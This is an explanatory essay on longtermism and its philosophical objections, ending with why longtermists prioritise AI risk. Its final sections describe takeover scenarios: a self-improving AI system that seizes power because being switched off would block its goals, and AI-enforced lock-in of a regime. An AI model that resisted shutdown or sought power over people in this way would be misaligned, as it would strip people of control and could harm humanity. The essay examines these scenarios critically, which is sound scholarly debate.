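# Longtermism: the case for putting the far future first, and its bearing on AI risk

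## What longtermism claims and how the argument runs

Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. "Long-term" here means much longer than it does in politics or business. Calls to think ahead about climate or poverty usually look a few decades out, perhaps a century. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe a view on which the right thing to do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. Longtermism developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund ways to do the most good. Its strong form holds that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our most important decisions.

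The philosopher William MacAskill gave the best-known popular statement of longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His argument has three premises: future people count, there may be very many of them, and people alive today can affect their lives. *The case for longtermism* (MacAskill, 2024), the opening chapter of the book's 2024 edition, begins from the first premise. Future people don't exist yet, but they will, and their lives will go well or badly. They have no political power to defend their interests. Few people would deny any of the premises outright. People disagree mostly about how much follows from them, since someone can agree that future people count while giving their interests little weight, or agree that we affect their lives while having no idea how.

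The argument predates the term "longtermism". In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that under total utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much total welfare as possible, people should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Many philosophers reject total utilitarianism and so need not accept this conclusion. Beckstead's doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argued from somewhat broader assumptions. Its main thesis is that what matters most, from a global perspective, is to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the course that humanity's descendants follow over millions, billions and even trillions of years.

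Beckstead argues for this in a few steps. Humanity may survive for that long, and that possibility makes the expected value of the future astronomically great. Some things humanity could do would shape its trajectory "in not-ridiculously-small ways". If the future is worth that much and we can shape it to that extent, then shaping it well matters most. Beckstead adds that the thesis is only about good and bad consequences, and sets aside other moral considerations such as rights, promises and duties to one's family. It also doesn't imply that everyone should think about the far future all the time.

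### Strong longtermism, stated exactly

"Matters most" is still vague. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper that later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, tried to make it precise enough to check against numbers. They separate an axiological claim, about which options are best, from a deontic claim, about what we ought to do. Axiological strong longtermism has two clauses, both restricted to the most important decision situations that people face today:

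- (i) "Every option that is near-best overall" is also "near-best for the far future."
- (ii) Every such option "delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future."

The far future starts surprisingly late, say 100 years after the decision. "Near-best" means providing nearly all of the maximum available benefit. "Benefit" means the improvement expected, given present information, over a baseline in which the money or time is wasted.

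To establish both clauses, Greaves and MacAskill argue that the largest far-future benefit anyone can get without doing net harm in the near future is many times greater than the largest near-future benefit. A toy example shows why this is enough. Suppose the best available near-future benefit is 1 unit and the best harmless far-future benefit is 1,000. An option within 10% of the best overall must be worth at least 900. At most 1 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 899 come from the far future, as clause (ii) requires. Clause (i) also follows if we leave out options that do net near-term harm, because 1,000 is then the most any option can do for the far future, and 899 is close to that.

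They have in mind a society or an individual deciding how to spend money that could go to any cause, and an individual choosing a career. They don't claim that the far future should settle everyday choices, or even most government policy. They also aren't sure the thesis would hold in a world that already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney stress in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish a minimal form of the view, and that a more expansive form, in which longtermist reasons bear on many more choices and much larger sums, needs further argument.

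### The calculation

The comparison uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) explains this with a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. The same method gives an expected number of future people. Suppose humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years for which Earth stays habitable, and ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so 10¹⁷ people would live in that time, and a 0.1% chance of this adds 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, to the expected number.

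Greaves and MacAskill reach 10¹⁴ by another route and treat it as their restricted estimate. For this estimate, they assume ten billion lives a century for a million years on Earth, about as long as similar species last, and give no credence to space settlement or conscious digital minds. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, comes from a one-in-a-billion credence that biological humanity fills the solar system. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they think any reasonable figure is higher still. The estimates climb so fast because a small chance of a huge future can raise the expected number of people far more than a large chance of no future lowers it. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone who expects ten billion people per century for a million years gives 1% credence to a trillion per century for 100 million years, the expected number rises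 a hundredfold. The largest scenario that one takes even slightly seriously therefore dominates the estimate. Whether this is the central insight of longtermism or the first sign of a problem with it depends on one's attitude to tiny probabilities.

The size of the future supports the argument only if people can influence it. Most effects of most actions plausibly make no lasting difference, at least as far as anyone can foresee. The exceptions involve what Greaves and MacAskill call persistent states, which Greaves and colleagues illustrate with a golf ball on a windy green. The ball rolls back and forth, and a small push makes no predictable difference to where it is an hour later. But if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there, so a push that changes the odds of its dropping in has a lasting effect. Human extinction is one persistent state, and a world under the permanent control of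 an advanced AI system with bad goals might be another. Both are existential catastrophes, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their near-term benchmark. The nets prevent malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as roughly the most good that money can do in the near future, setting animals aside, and ignore any long-run effects.

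In the AI case, suppose there is a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe, as bad as extinction or worse, over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. That spending then reduces the risk by 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000. A $100 donation is one ten-millionth of that sum, so it reduces the risk by one in a trillion. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, the $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. On the low estimate of future lives, it does as much good as saving a million, and on the restricted estimate, 100.

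The other two cases work the same way. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of extinction this century at about 1 in 22,000, an average of two widely differing published estimates, and suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut it by 1%. For asteroids, the chance that one more than 10 km across hits Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would cause extinction 1% of the time, that advance warning would cut that risk by 5%, and that finding the remaining large asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion.

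| Lives per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

On the main estimate, every option in the table beats bednets by a huge margin. On the low estimate, asteroid detection still beats them, but only by a factor of 12. On the restricted estimate, pandemic spending falls just short of bednets, asteroid detection falls far short, and only AI spending beats them. (The asteroid survey that NASA began in 1996 would have narrowly beaten bednets even on this estimate, at 0.05 lives per $100, but that money has been spent and the asteroids that were easy to find have been mapped.) So a reader who sets aside galactic civilisations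 can still reach strong longtermism, but the argument then depends entirely on the AI estimate.

The AI row has the least well-supported inputs. The asteroid figures are based on telescope observations and crater records. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence, and both of their inputs are judgements. Their 0.1% risk estimate is at least well below the survey results they cite, including a median answer of 5% from 352 AI researchers. No survey supports the other input, that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes. That estimate also dates from 2021, when, by their account, the only major foundation with a focus on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it.

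On the restricted estimate, spending on AI risk saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as bednets. To prefer bednets, a sceptic who grants the 0.1% risk would have to believe that $1 billion of careful spending averts fewer than one in 400,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Greaves and MacAskill consider an even more pessimistic combination, with both the risk and the proportion averted at 0.001%, which gives 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets save. They call that combination unreasonable but grant that the issue is contentious. They seem right that it would be strange to expect so little from work that helps. It's less strange if one suspects that some of the work does harm, since the average effect could then be close to zero or negative. The estimate's large margin for error about the size of the effect doesn't protect against being wrong about its direction.

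### Why the date must not matter

Every figure in the table gives a life in the year 100,000 the same weight as a life today. Economists often apply a positive rate of pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. Even a small rate defeats the argument for longtermism because it compounds. At 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now has about 1/21,000 the weight of a life today.

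The restricted estimate assumes ten billion lives in every century for ever. A 1% discount rate shrinks that entire future to the equivalent of about ten billion lives, or one century's worth, and only about 3.7 billion of those come after the first hundred years. The $100 spent on AI then does about 0.004 lives' worth of good in the far future, roughly a sixth of what bednets do. Greaves and MacAskill accept this, calling a zero rate near-essential to their argument and saying that even a modest positive rate would defeat it.

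The case for a zero rate of pure time preference starts by separating that preference from other reasons for discounting. A pound now is worth more than a pound in ten years, because people expect to be richer by then and an extra pound does less for a richer person. This reason doesn't apply to pain, which is no milder because the sufferer is richer or because it happens later. The risk that future people will never exist is also a separate reason, and the expected number of lives already accounts for it. Greaves and colleagues give a test case in which you can spare one person torture in ten years, or spare two people the same torture in a hundred years, and nothing else depends on your choice. It seems clear that you should spare the two. But a 1% rate would require you to spare the one, since ninety more years of discounting makes each of the later victims count for about 0.4 of the earlier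 one.

Greaves and MacAskill describe the zero rate as a near-universal consensus among moral philosophers and as reasonably widespread among economists. The claim about economists is a little generous, since 38% of the discounting experts in the survey they cite agreed with a zero rate.

Partiality is a better reply than impatience. Most people think they may, and perhaps should, care more about their own children than about strangers. One could extend this to whole generations, since we share a world with our contemporaries and very little with people in the year 50,000. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some plausible models of partiality give contemporaries extra weight, but doubt that it is enough to matter. This looks right for the AI row. If each living person counts for as much as 100 future people, AI spending still comes out ahead on every estimate, by a factor of 40 on the restricted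 one, though asteroid detection would fall behind on the low estimate. There is also no obvious reason for partiality to compound over time. Someone living 50,000 years from now is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone living 5,000 years from now, whereas a 1% annual discount rate makes the later person count for less by a factor with nearly 200 digits. Partiality would defeat the argument only if it were so strong that distant strangers counted for almost nothing, and few people would accept that about strangers who are distant in space.

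### From "best" to "ought"

If all of this works, it shows that certain options are best, but on most moral views people don't always have to do what's best. There may be side-constraints, which are things one must not do even for a good result, such as violating someone's rights. There may also be personal prerogatives, which allow people to give their own lives and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. Deontic strong longtermism says that in the most important decisions we ought to choose options that are near-best for the far future and do most of their good there. Greaves and MacAskill defend this claim with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument, which has two premises.

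1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint is in play, and any claim people have to favour their own interests is comparatively minor, one ought to pick an option that is near-best.
2. The most important decisions that people face today are like this.

Everyday moral judgments support the first premise. Greaves and colleagues adapt a famous example of Peter Singer's, in which a child asks you to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. You may decline, even if her joy would outweigh the loss of your clothes, but you may not decline if the child herself is drowning. You would ruin the same clothes in both cases, but far more is at stake in the second. The second premise rests on the calculation and on the observation that choosing one charity or career over another rarely violates anyone's rights or demands an extreme sacrifice from people in rich countries. The wording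 also keeps the argument from justifying atrocities for the sake of the distant future, because serious side-constraints do apply to atrocities.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen attacks the first premise as stated in the paper's 2019 draft, which said that when the stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant in comparison. The counterexample comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful shocks. The only way to rescue him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Most people think we should rescue Jones however many viewers this annoys. But if enjoying a match is good at all, enough viewers would make the total good at stake as large as you like, so high stakes alone don't settle what we ought to do.

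Mogensen uses a chain of cases to answer the view that saving Jones is simply the better outcome and that no number of small pleasures adds up to his agony. It's better to spare very many people a pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones, better again to spare many more people a pain slightly milder than that, and so on down to missing a football match. If "better than" holds between the two ends of the chain whenever it holds at each step, letting the match run is better than saving Jones. Mogensen argues that "ought" doesn't work this way, using a case from Johann Frick and Frances Kamm. You ought to divert a train away from five people and towards one, killing that one, rather than let the five die. You ought to let the five die rather than push someone in front of the train who would stop it and survive with terrible injuries. But if the same person would be the victim either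 way, it doesn't follow that you ought to kill them by diverting the train rather than push them, since pushing is better for them and worse for nobody.

A typical longtermist project gives each of an enormous number of possible people a tiny chance of a large benefit. If we weigh each person's claim by their chance of benefiting, each of those people has a claim about as weak as a football viewer's, while a child whom a bednet would save has one more like Jones's. Mogensen also appeals to the non-identity problem. Anything big enough to alter the far future also alters who meets whom and when they have children, so different people come to exist. If we neglect the future and it goes worse, the people living in it can't complain that we made them worse off, because they would never have been born if we had acted otherwise. Mogensen thinks this makes it at least plausible that longtermist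 options are best by an astronomical margin and yet we have no duty to choose them.

Greaves and MacAskill respond in the 2021 paper that both objections would also rule out duties people clearly have. Against the first, they cite a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War and someone deciding whether to vote. The expected benefit to any one other person is tiny, but in at least some such cases there is clearly a duty. Against the second, they cite climate policy. Nearly all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any policy that limits the damage will also change who is born. If changing who is born cancelled our obligations, the welfare of future people would give governments no duty to act on climate change, which Greaves and MacAskill find plainly wrong.

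The climate answer supports *some* duty to future people, since it's very hard to believe that the welfare of people in 2200 places no demands on us merely because our choices determine who they are. But the argument from what is best to what we ought to do needs that duty to outweigh saving people who are alive now. A government can usually cut emissions without giving up the chance to save someone in immediate danger. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote, credited to an anonymous referee, that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save the lives of many identified people, and that choosing between near-term and far-future spending may be different for that reason.

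## The main objections: population, prediction and tiny probabilities

In their calculation, Greaves and MacAskill count every extra future life as a gain, put a number on every uncertainty, and let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a near-certain smaller one. Critics have attacked each of these steps. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants all of them and argues that the future is still worth much less than longtermists think.

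### Population ethics

Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that would have followed. The total view supports this judgment. On that view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so happy lives that never happen are a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but it isn't worse for the people who would have come later, because they never exist. Someone who holds this view has little reason to fund asteroid detection or pandemic preparedness for the sake of the far future.

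The total view has a well-known problem of its own. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with wonderful lives, each at a welfare level of 100, and another has 2 trillion people with lives barely worth living, each at a level of 1. The second world contains twice as much welfare, so it is better on the total view. However many people the first world has, and however good their lives are, a large enough second world would still be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers reject the total view because of it.

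Longtermists can reply without defending the total view. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI catastrophe need not leave the future empty. A misaligned AI system, or a dictator who used AI to keep power, might rule a vast civilisation for as long as it lasts, and work on AI could make the lives in that civilisation better. Improving a large future that will exist anyway is good on most theories of population. Even a pessimist who expects more suffering than happiness, and so would not want to prevent extinction, has reason to support it.

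Narrow person-affecting views still pose a problem for the longtermist argument, because they hold that outcomes containing different people can't be compared. Anything that changes the course of AI also changes who is born, so a narrow view can't rank a flourishing future above a miserable one. Some theorists likewise refuse to compare populations of different sizes. Greaves and MacAskill call such views implausible for this reason, and they seem right. Wide person-affecting views avoid the problem by pairing each member of the smaller population with someone in the larger one and comparing how well off the two are. These views tend to have the same implications as the total view about AI catastrophes.

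Beckstead distinguishes strict views from moderate ones, which count extra people for something but for less than people who will exist anyway. Moderate views weaken the argument only a little, for the same reason that giving extra weight to our contemporaries does.

Strict person-affecting views weaken the case more. The estimate for AI covers every catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and a strict view removes the far-future loss from those that simply end in extinction. In many of the remaining scenarios, the population would consist mostly of digital minds, to which the restricted estimate assigns zero probability. So someone who holds a strict view and also doubts that computers can be conscious is left mainly with scenarios in which a dictator rules human beings for a very long time. That may still be worth preventing, but it is a much smaller risk than the one in the original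 calculation.

### Cluelessness

Shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday slightly changes the traffic, which changes who meets whom and eventually who is born. Over centuries, these effects will almost certainly matter more than anything you buy. Some philosophers have concluded that nobody can base even everyday choices on the overall good. Greaves and MacAskill reply that you have no more reason to expect good unforeseeable effects from shopping on Tuesday than on Wednesday, so these effects cancel out in expectation. This kind of uncertainty is called simple cluelessness, and it is fairly harmless.

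Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons for and against an action and no good way to weigh them. Safety research might make AI systems easier to control, but it might also strengthen whoever owns them, or make them more profitable, which could speed up the development of more dangerous ones. These effects aren't symmetrical, so there's no reason to think they cancel out, and any precise figure for the net effect looks made up.

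One response is to replace precise probabilities with a set of probability functions that fit the evidence, and to call one option better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set. This makes longtermism much harder to defend. On Greaves and MacAskill's most pessimistic combination of numbers, AI spending saves fewer lives than bednets. With precise probabilities, they only need to claim that these numbers are not a reasonable best guess, but with sets they need to claim that no reasonable set includes such a function. They do claim this, but they admit it is less clear.

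Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* applies a permissive rule to such cases, on which you may choose any option that no alternative beats on every probability function. He concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that fits longtermism without playing down how uncertain we are. This gives little support to funding bednets instead, because their long-run effects are also unknown, and if we are clueless about every option, the rule permits nearly all of them.

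Another worry is that the most important considerations haven't occurred to anyone. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, whose position may be much like ours. With hindsight, perhaps the best thing they could have done was to bring forward the scientific and industrial revolutions, but they had no idea these were coming. They might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence.

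The reply is that a decision can be rational given what you know, even if you know that you're missing things. You can add a catch-all possibility to your model for everything you haven't thought of. The argument only needs one option that beats bednets. That option sets a lower bound on what we can do for the far future, and unknown opportunities could only raise it. This seems to defend the medieval longtermists' rationality better than their usefulness. You also have to give the catch-all a value, and it's unclear whether the things we haven't thought of count for or against funding AI safety.

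Greaves and MacAskill add that a society that doesn't know what to do can pay for research or save its money until it knows more. Risky investments returned about 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015, and even a 90% chance that a later government misuses the fund within a century is equivalent to losing only about 2% a year. Medieval longtermists would probably have done better to save than to go on crusade if their trustees eventually took an interest in science, but assuming that they would takes some confidence about the long run.

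Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly sharpened the problem. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose that we set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide on the rest. They think this favours near-term causes. The main drawback is that bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. They argue that if the theory is extended in a natural way to series of choices, these circular rankings don't lead people into a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

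Anthony DiGiovanni, one of their co-authors, goes further and argues that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to justify any verdict on which actions do more good overall. The Effective Altruism Forum's 2026 call for papers invited critiques of this argument. One reply is that the argument would also rule out everyday judgments, since nobody can list everything that might follow from eating a sandwich. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely, but have nothing like this for the far future. The forum received 76 essays, according to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, but the judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, have all written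 in defence of some form of cluelessness.

The difficulty of prediction is less of a problem for AI work than for most longtermist projects. Medieval longtermists would have had to foresee centuries of social change, whereas people who work on AI risk need to predict their effect on something they expect fairly soon, and then rely on the result to last. They may well be right that their work helps, but strong longtermism requires more than a reasonable hunch because it is a claim about which options are best. It's hard to see how that claim could be established if reasonable people can disagree about whether the work does more good than harm.

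### Fanaticism

Suppose we do have precise probabilities. Our influence on the future may still fade too quickly to matter. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the probability that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years by some small amount p. That difference then lasts until something cancels it, such as a later catastrophe, or a new civilisation that would have filled the gap left by ours. If such events happen at a rate of r a year, the expected value of the second grant is

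p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt

where t is the time in years after that first millennium, V(t) is the yearly value of having a civilisation at that time, and e^(−rt) is the probability that nothing has cancelled the difference yet.

Tarsney chooses a very low p by assuming that all human labour for 1,000 years could raise the probability of survival by one percentage point. The share of that labour that $1 million pays for then raises it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In the first of two models, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, so V grows roughly with the cube of time. Existential risk work is then the better choice if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. In the second model, humanity stays on Earth and V is constant, so the threshold drops to 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding.

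Uncertainty about these numbers greatly strengthens the case for longtermism. If we give space settlement a probability of one in a thousand and, if it happens, give a probability of one in a thousand to r being no more than one in a million a year, the grant for existential risk is at least 47 times as good as the one for public health. However, nearly all of this value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario in which the grant has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism succeeds if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities.

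Many people think expected value goes wrong when probabilities are tiny. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Preferring such gambles however small the chance, as long as the prize is big enough, is called fanaticism. Bostrom's thought experiment Pascal's mugging makes fanaticism look absurd. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a fantastic reward tomorrow. However little you believe the stranger, the promised reward can always be made large enough that handing over your wallet has the higher expected value.

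Ignoring very small probabilities is harder than it sounds, as Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show. Suppose you can save a thousand lives for certain. Lowering the chance of success by 1% while multiplying the number of lives by ten looks like a clear improvement. After about 2,750 of these steps the chance is one in a trillion, and if every step was an improvement, the final gamble is better than the sure thousand. To reject that conclusion, you have to either deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement or be "timid", which means holding that at some step no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Timidity leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases, and it can make the right choice depend on what happens in parts of the universe that the choice can't affect.

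So both sides have something unpleasant to accept, and Greaves and MacAskill tentatively accept fanaticism. They also doubt that longtermism needs it, at least for whole societies. On their estimate, $1 billion of AI spending has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million. A donor who gives $10,000 has a chance of only 1 in 10 billion, and they concede that this may be too small. (Their paper prints $10 billion instead of $1 billion in the donor example, which would make the chance 1 in 100 billion.)

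The gap between society and the donor doesn't seem very important. If society should spend the $1 billion, it would be strange if none of 100,000 donors had good reason to give $10,000 towards it. A bigger problem is that 1 in 100,000 is only the chance of averting the catastrophe. On the main estimate, nearly all the value also depends on humanity later settling space or creating digital minds. People who distrust tiny probabilities can use the restricted estimate, which depends on neither, but they lose the enormous margin that was supposed to make the argument robust.

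### The time of perils

Longtermists often think that existential risk is high. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at one in six by 2100. Thorstad argues that high risk usually makes it less important to reduce risk, though you might expect the opposite.

Suppose that every century of human existence is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

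v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At 20% risk this comes to just 4v. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and later centuries' risk stays the same, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, or v/r in total. The benefit is therefore fr × v/r, or fv. It doesn't depend on r, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to gain. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one century.

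This matters a lot for the calculation about AI. At a constant 20% risk per century, averting a catastrophe gains an expected five centuries, or 50 billion lives, instead of the 10¹⁴ in the restricted estimate. If $1 billion still lowers the risk by one in 100,000, then $100 saves 0.05 lives, which is twice as good as bednets instead of 4,000 times as good. Someone who thinks the risk is that high might also expect the money to remove more of it. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds the same pattern for pandemics. In one published model, biosecurity costs $18 to $50 per year of life gained. That hardly changes if the total risk is 1% per century, but at 20% it rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health programmes.

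More optimistic assumptions don't necessarily help. Suppose existential risk is 20% per century, and let v be the value of this century. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 4.5v. If every century is instead worth v, cutting the risk by 90% in all of them, which nobody knows how to do, is worth 45v.

What does help is the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if we survive. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when risk stays at 20% for some number of centuries and then drops for good:

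| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The draft's text gives 160 for two perilous centuries followed by 0.1% risk, but the formula and the table both give 16.) The perilous period has to be short as well as temporary. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but could expect a long life afterwards, you'd do a lot to improve your odds. If you faced the same chance every day for a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did today, so you'd have much less reason to try.

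Thorstad considers several reasons to expect safety soon and finds them weak. Humanity might become wiser, but those who hope for this say little about how wisdom would reduce risk by so much. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as in a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, but that model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry longtermists most come from technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 this century, and a small colony on Mars probably wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence.

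Longtermists can reply that we don't need to be confident in the time of perils. If you give it only a 1% chance, but assume that under it the perils last two centuries and the later risk is one in ten million per century, the same 10% cut is worth about 1,600v. Thorstad has accepted in online discussion that even a one-in-a-million credence can produce astronomical values on many assumptions, but he thinks longtermists still have to argue for that credence. Under the hypothesis, a risk that has been rising will soon fall almost to nothing and stay there forever. Few quantities behave like this, so without a specific argument the probability might be below one in a million or even one in a billion. A version in which risk falls but rises again from time to time is easier to believe, but it makes the future much less valuable.

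Thorstad also treats the objections as cumulative. A credence of one in 100,000 divides the value of longtermist work by 100,000, and doubts about population ethics or about whether the future will be good may reduce it further. I think this is right, but how much it matters depends on the starting estimate. On the main estimate, AI spending beats bednets by a factor of 40 trillion and could still come out ahead after very large reductions, but on the restricted estimate, dividing its value by 10,000 is enough to put it behind. Anyone who answers Thorstad by appealing to a small credence in an immense, safe future is relying on the kind of reasoning that the fanaticism objection calls into question.

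A good argument that the period of peril will be short would avoid this problem. The most popular one among longtermists is that advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage all the other risks. Thorstad mentions this argument in a note and sets it aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper.

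## Why longtermists put AI first, and what they want to secure

An AI system that controlled civilisation might keep everyone safe permanently, or it might be a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Longtermists put AI first largely because either outcome could be a persistent state, lasting for a very long time, like the hole in the golf ball example.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument applies when two long-lasting states of the world differ a lot in value, the world is in neither yet but may soon settle into one, and people can change how likely each is. Suppose the better state is worth a per year, the worse one b, and either would last T years. Raising the probability of the better state by p, at the expense of the worse one, is then worth p(a − b)T. We don't have to trace the action's effects from century to century, because T depends only on how stable the states are.

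### Takeover and entrenchment

Greaves and MacAskill describe two AI futures that fit this pattern. In one, an AI takeover, people build a system about as capable as themselves, and it designs better and better versions of itself until it far exceeds human abilities. More resources would help it with nearly any goal, and it can't pursue any goal if people switch it off, so it seizes control and kills or permanently suppresses humanity.

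In an entrenchment scenario, the threat is a human leader whose authoritarian country develops superintelligent AI well before its rivals and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellions, and an AI army makes a coup impossible. Before dying, the leader hands power to an AI successor with the same ideology. The successor might have learned that ideology from the leader's speeches, or it might be a digital copy of the leader's brain.

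Human regimes fall partly because rulers die and their successors disagree. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, explains why AI might change this. Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places, and reload an original version to check whether their goals have drifted. A government that used such agents to enforce its constitution could produce lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent.

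The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so nothing would be locked in for ever. But the argument doesn't require permanent lock-in, since even the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives assumes only a million years. A more serious problem for the argument is that nobody has seen an AI-enforced regime, so the belief that one would last even 10,000 years rests entirely on reasoning about what software could do.

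### Is AI risk still neglected?

The case for putting AI first also relied on how few people were working on it. People tend to fund the best opportunities first, so a neglected problem should have good ones left. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument.

Open Philanthropy, which was spending under $30 million a year when they wrote, is now called Coefficient Giving. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $351 million to AI safety and security and to building up the field in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a dozen other funders, whose expected spending brings the 2026 total to roughly $1.8 billion, with some double counting.

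This weakens the argument quite a bit, at least on the cautious numbers. If every doubling of annual spending does about the same amount of good, a common rule of thumb for diminishing returns, then an extra dollar does about 1/33 as much good at $1 billion a year as at $30 million. On the restricted estimate, a dollar of AI spending would then do about 120 times as much good as a dollar spent on bednets, instead of 4,000 times. The two would be almost equal for someone who gave only a 1% chance to the safe, long future that the estimate assumes. On the main estimate, a factor of 33 hardly matters. The field's spending is also still tiny compared with the 10% of world income at which Greaves and MacAskill become unsure of their thesis.

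Money may no longer be what the field lacks most. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing holding it back. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, as much as the whole foundation used to spend on AI annually. The longtermist case for working on AI risk has therefore held up better than the case for donating to it.

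### Would AI systems seek power?

The takeover scenario assumes that AI systems with many different goals would try to gain power over people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading arguments don't establish this. They start from the fact that power is useful for almost any goal. That doesn't show that most intelligent agents would pursue power, still less that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

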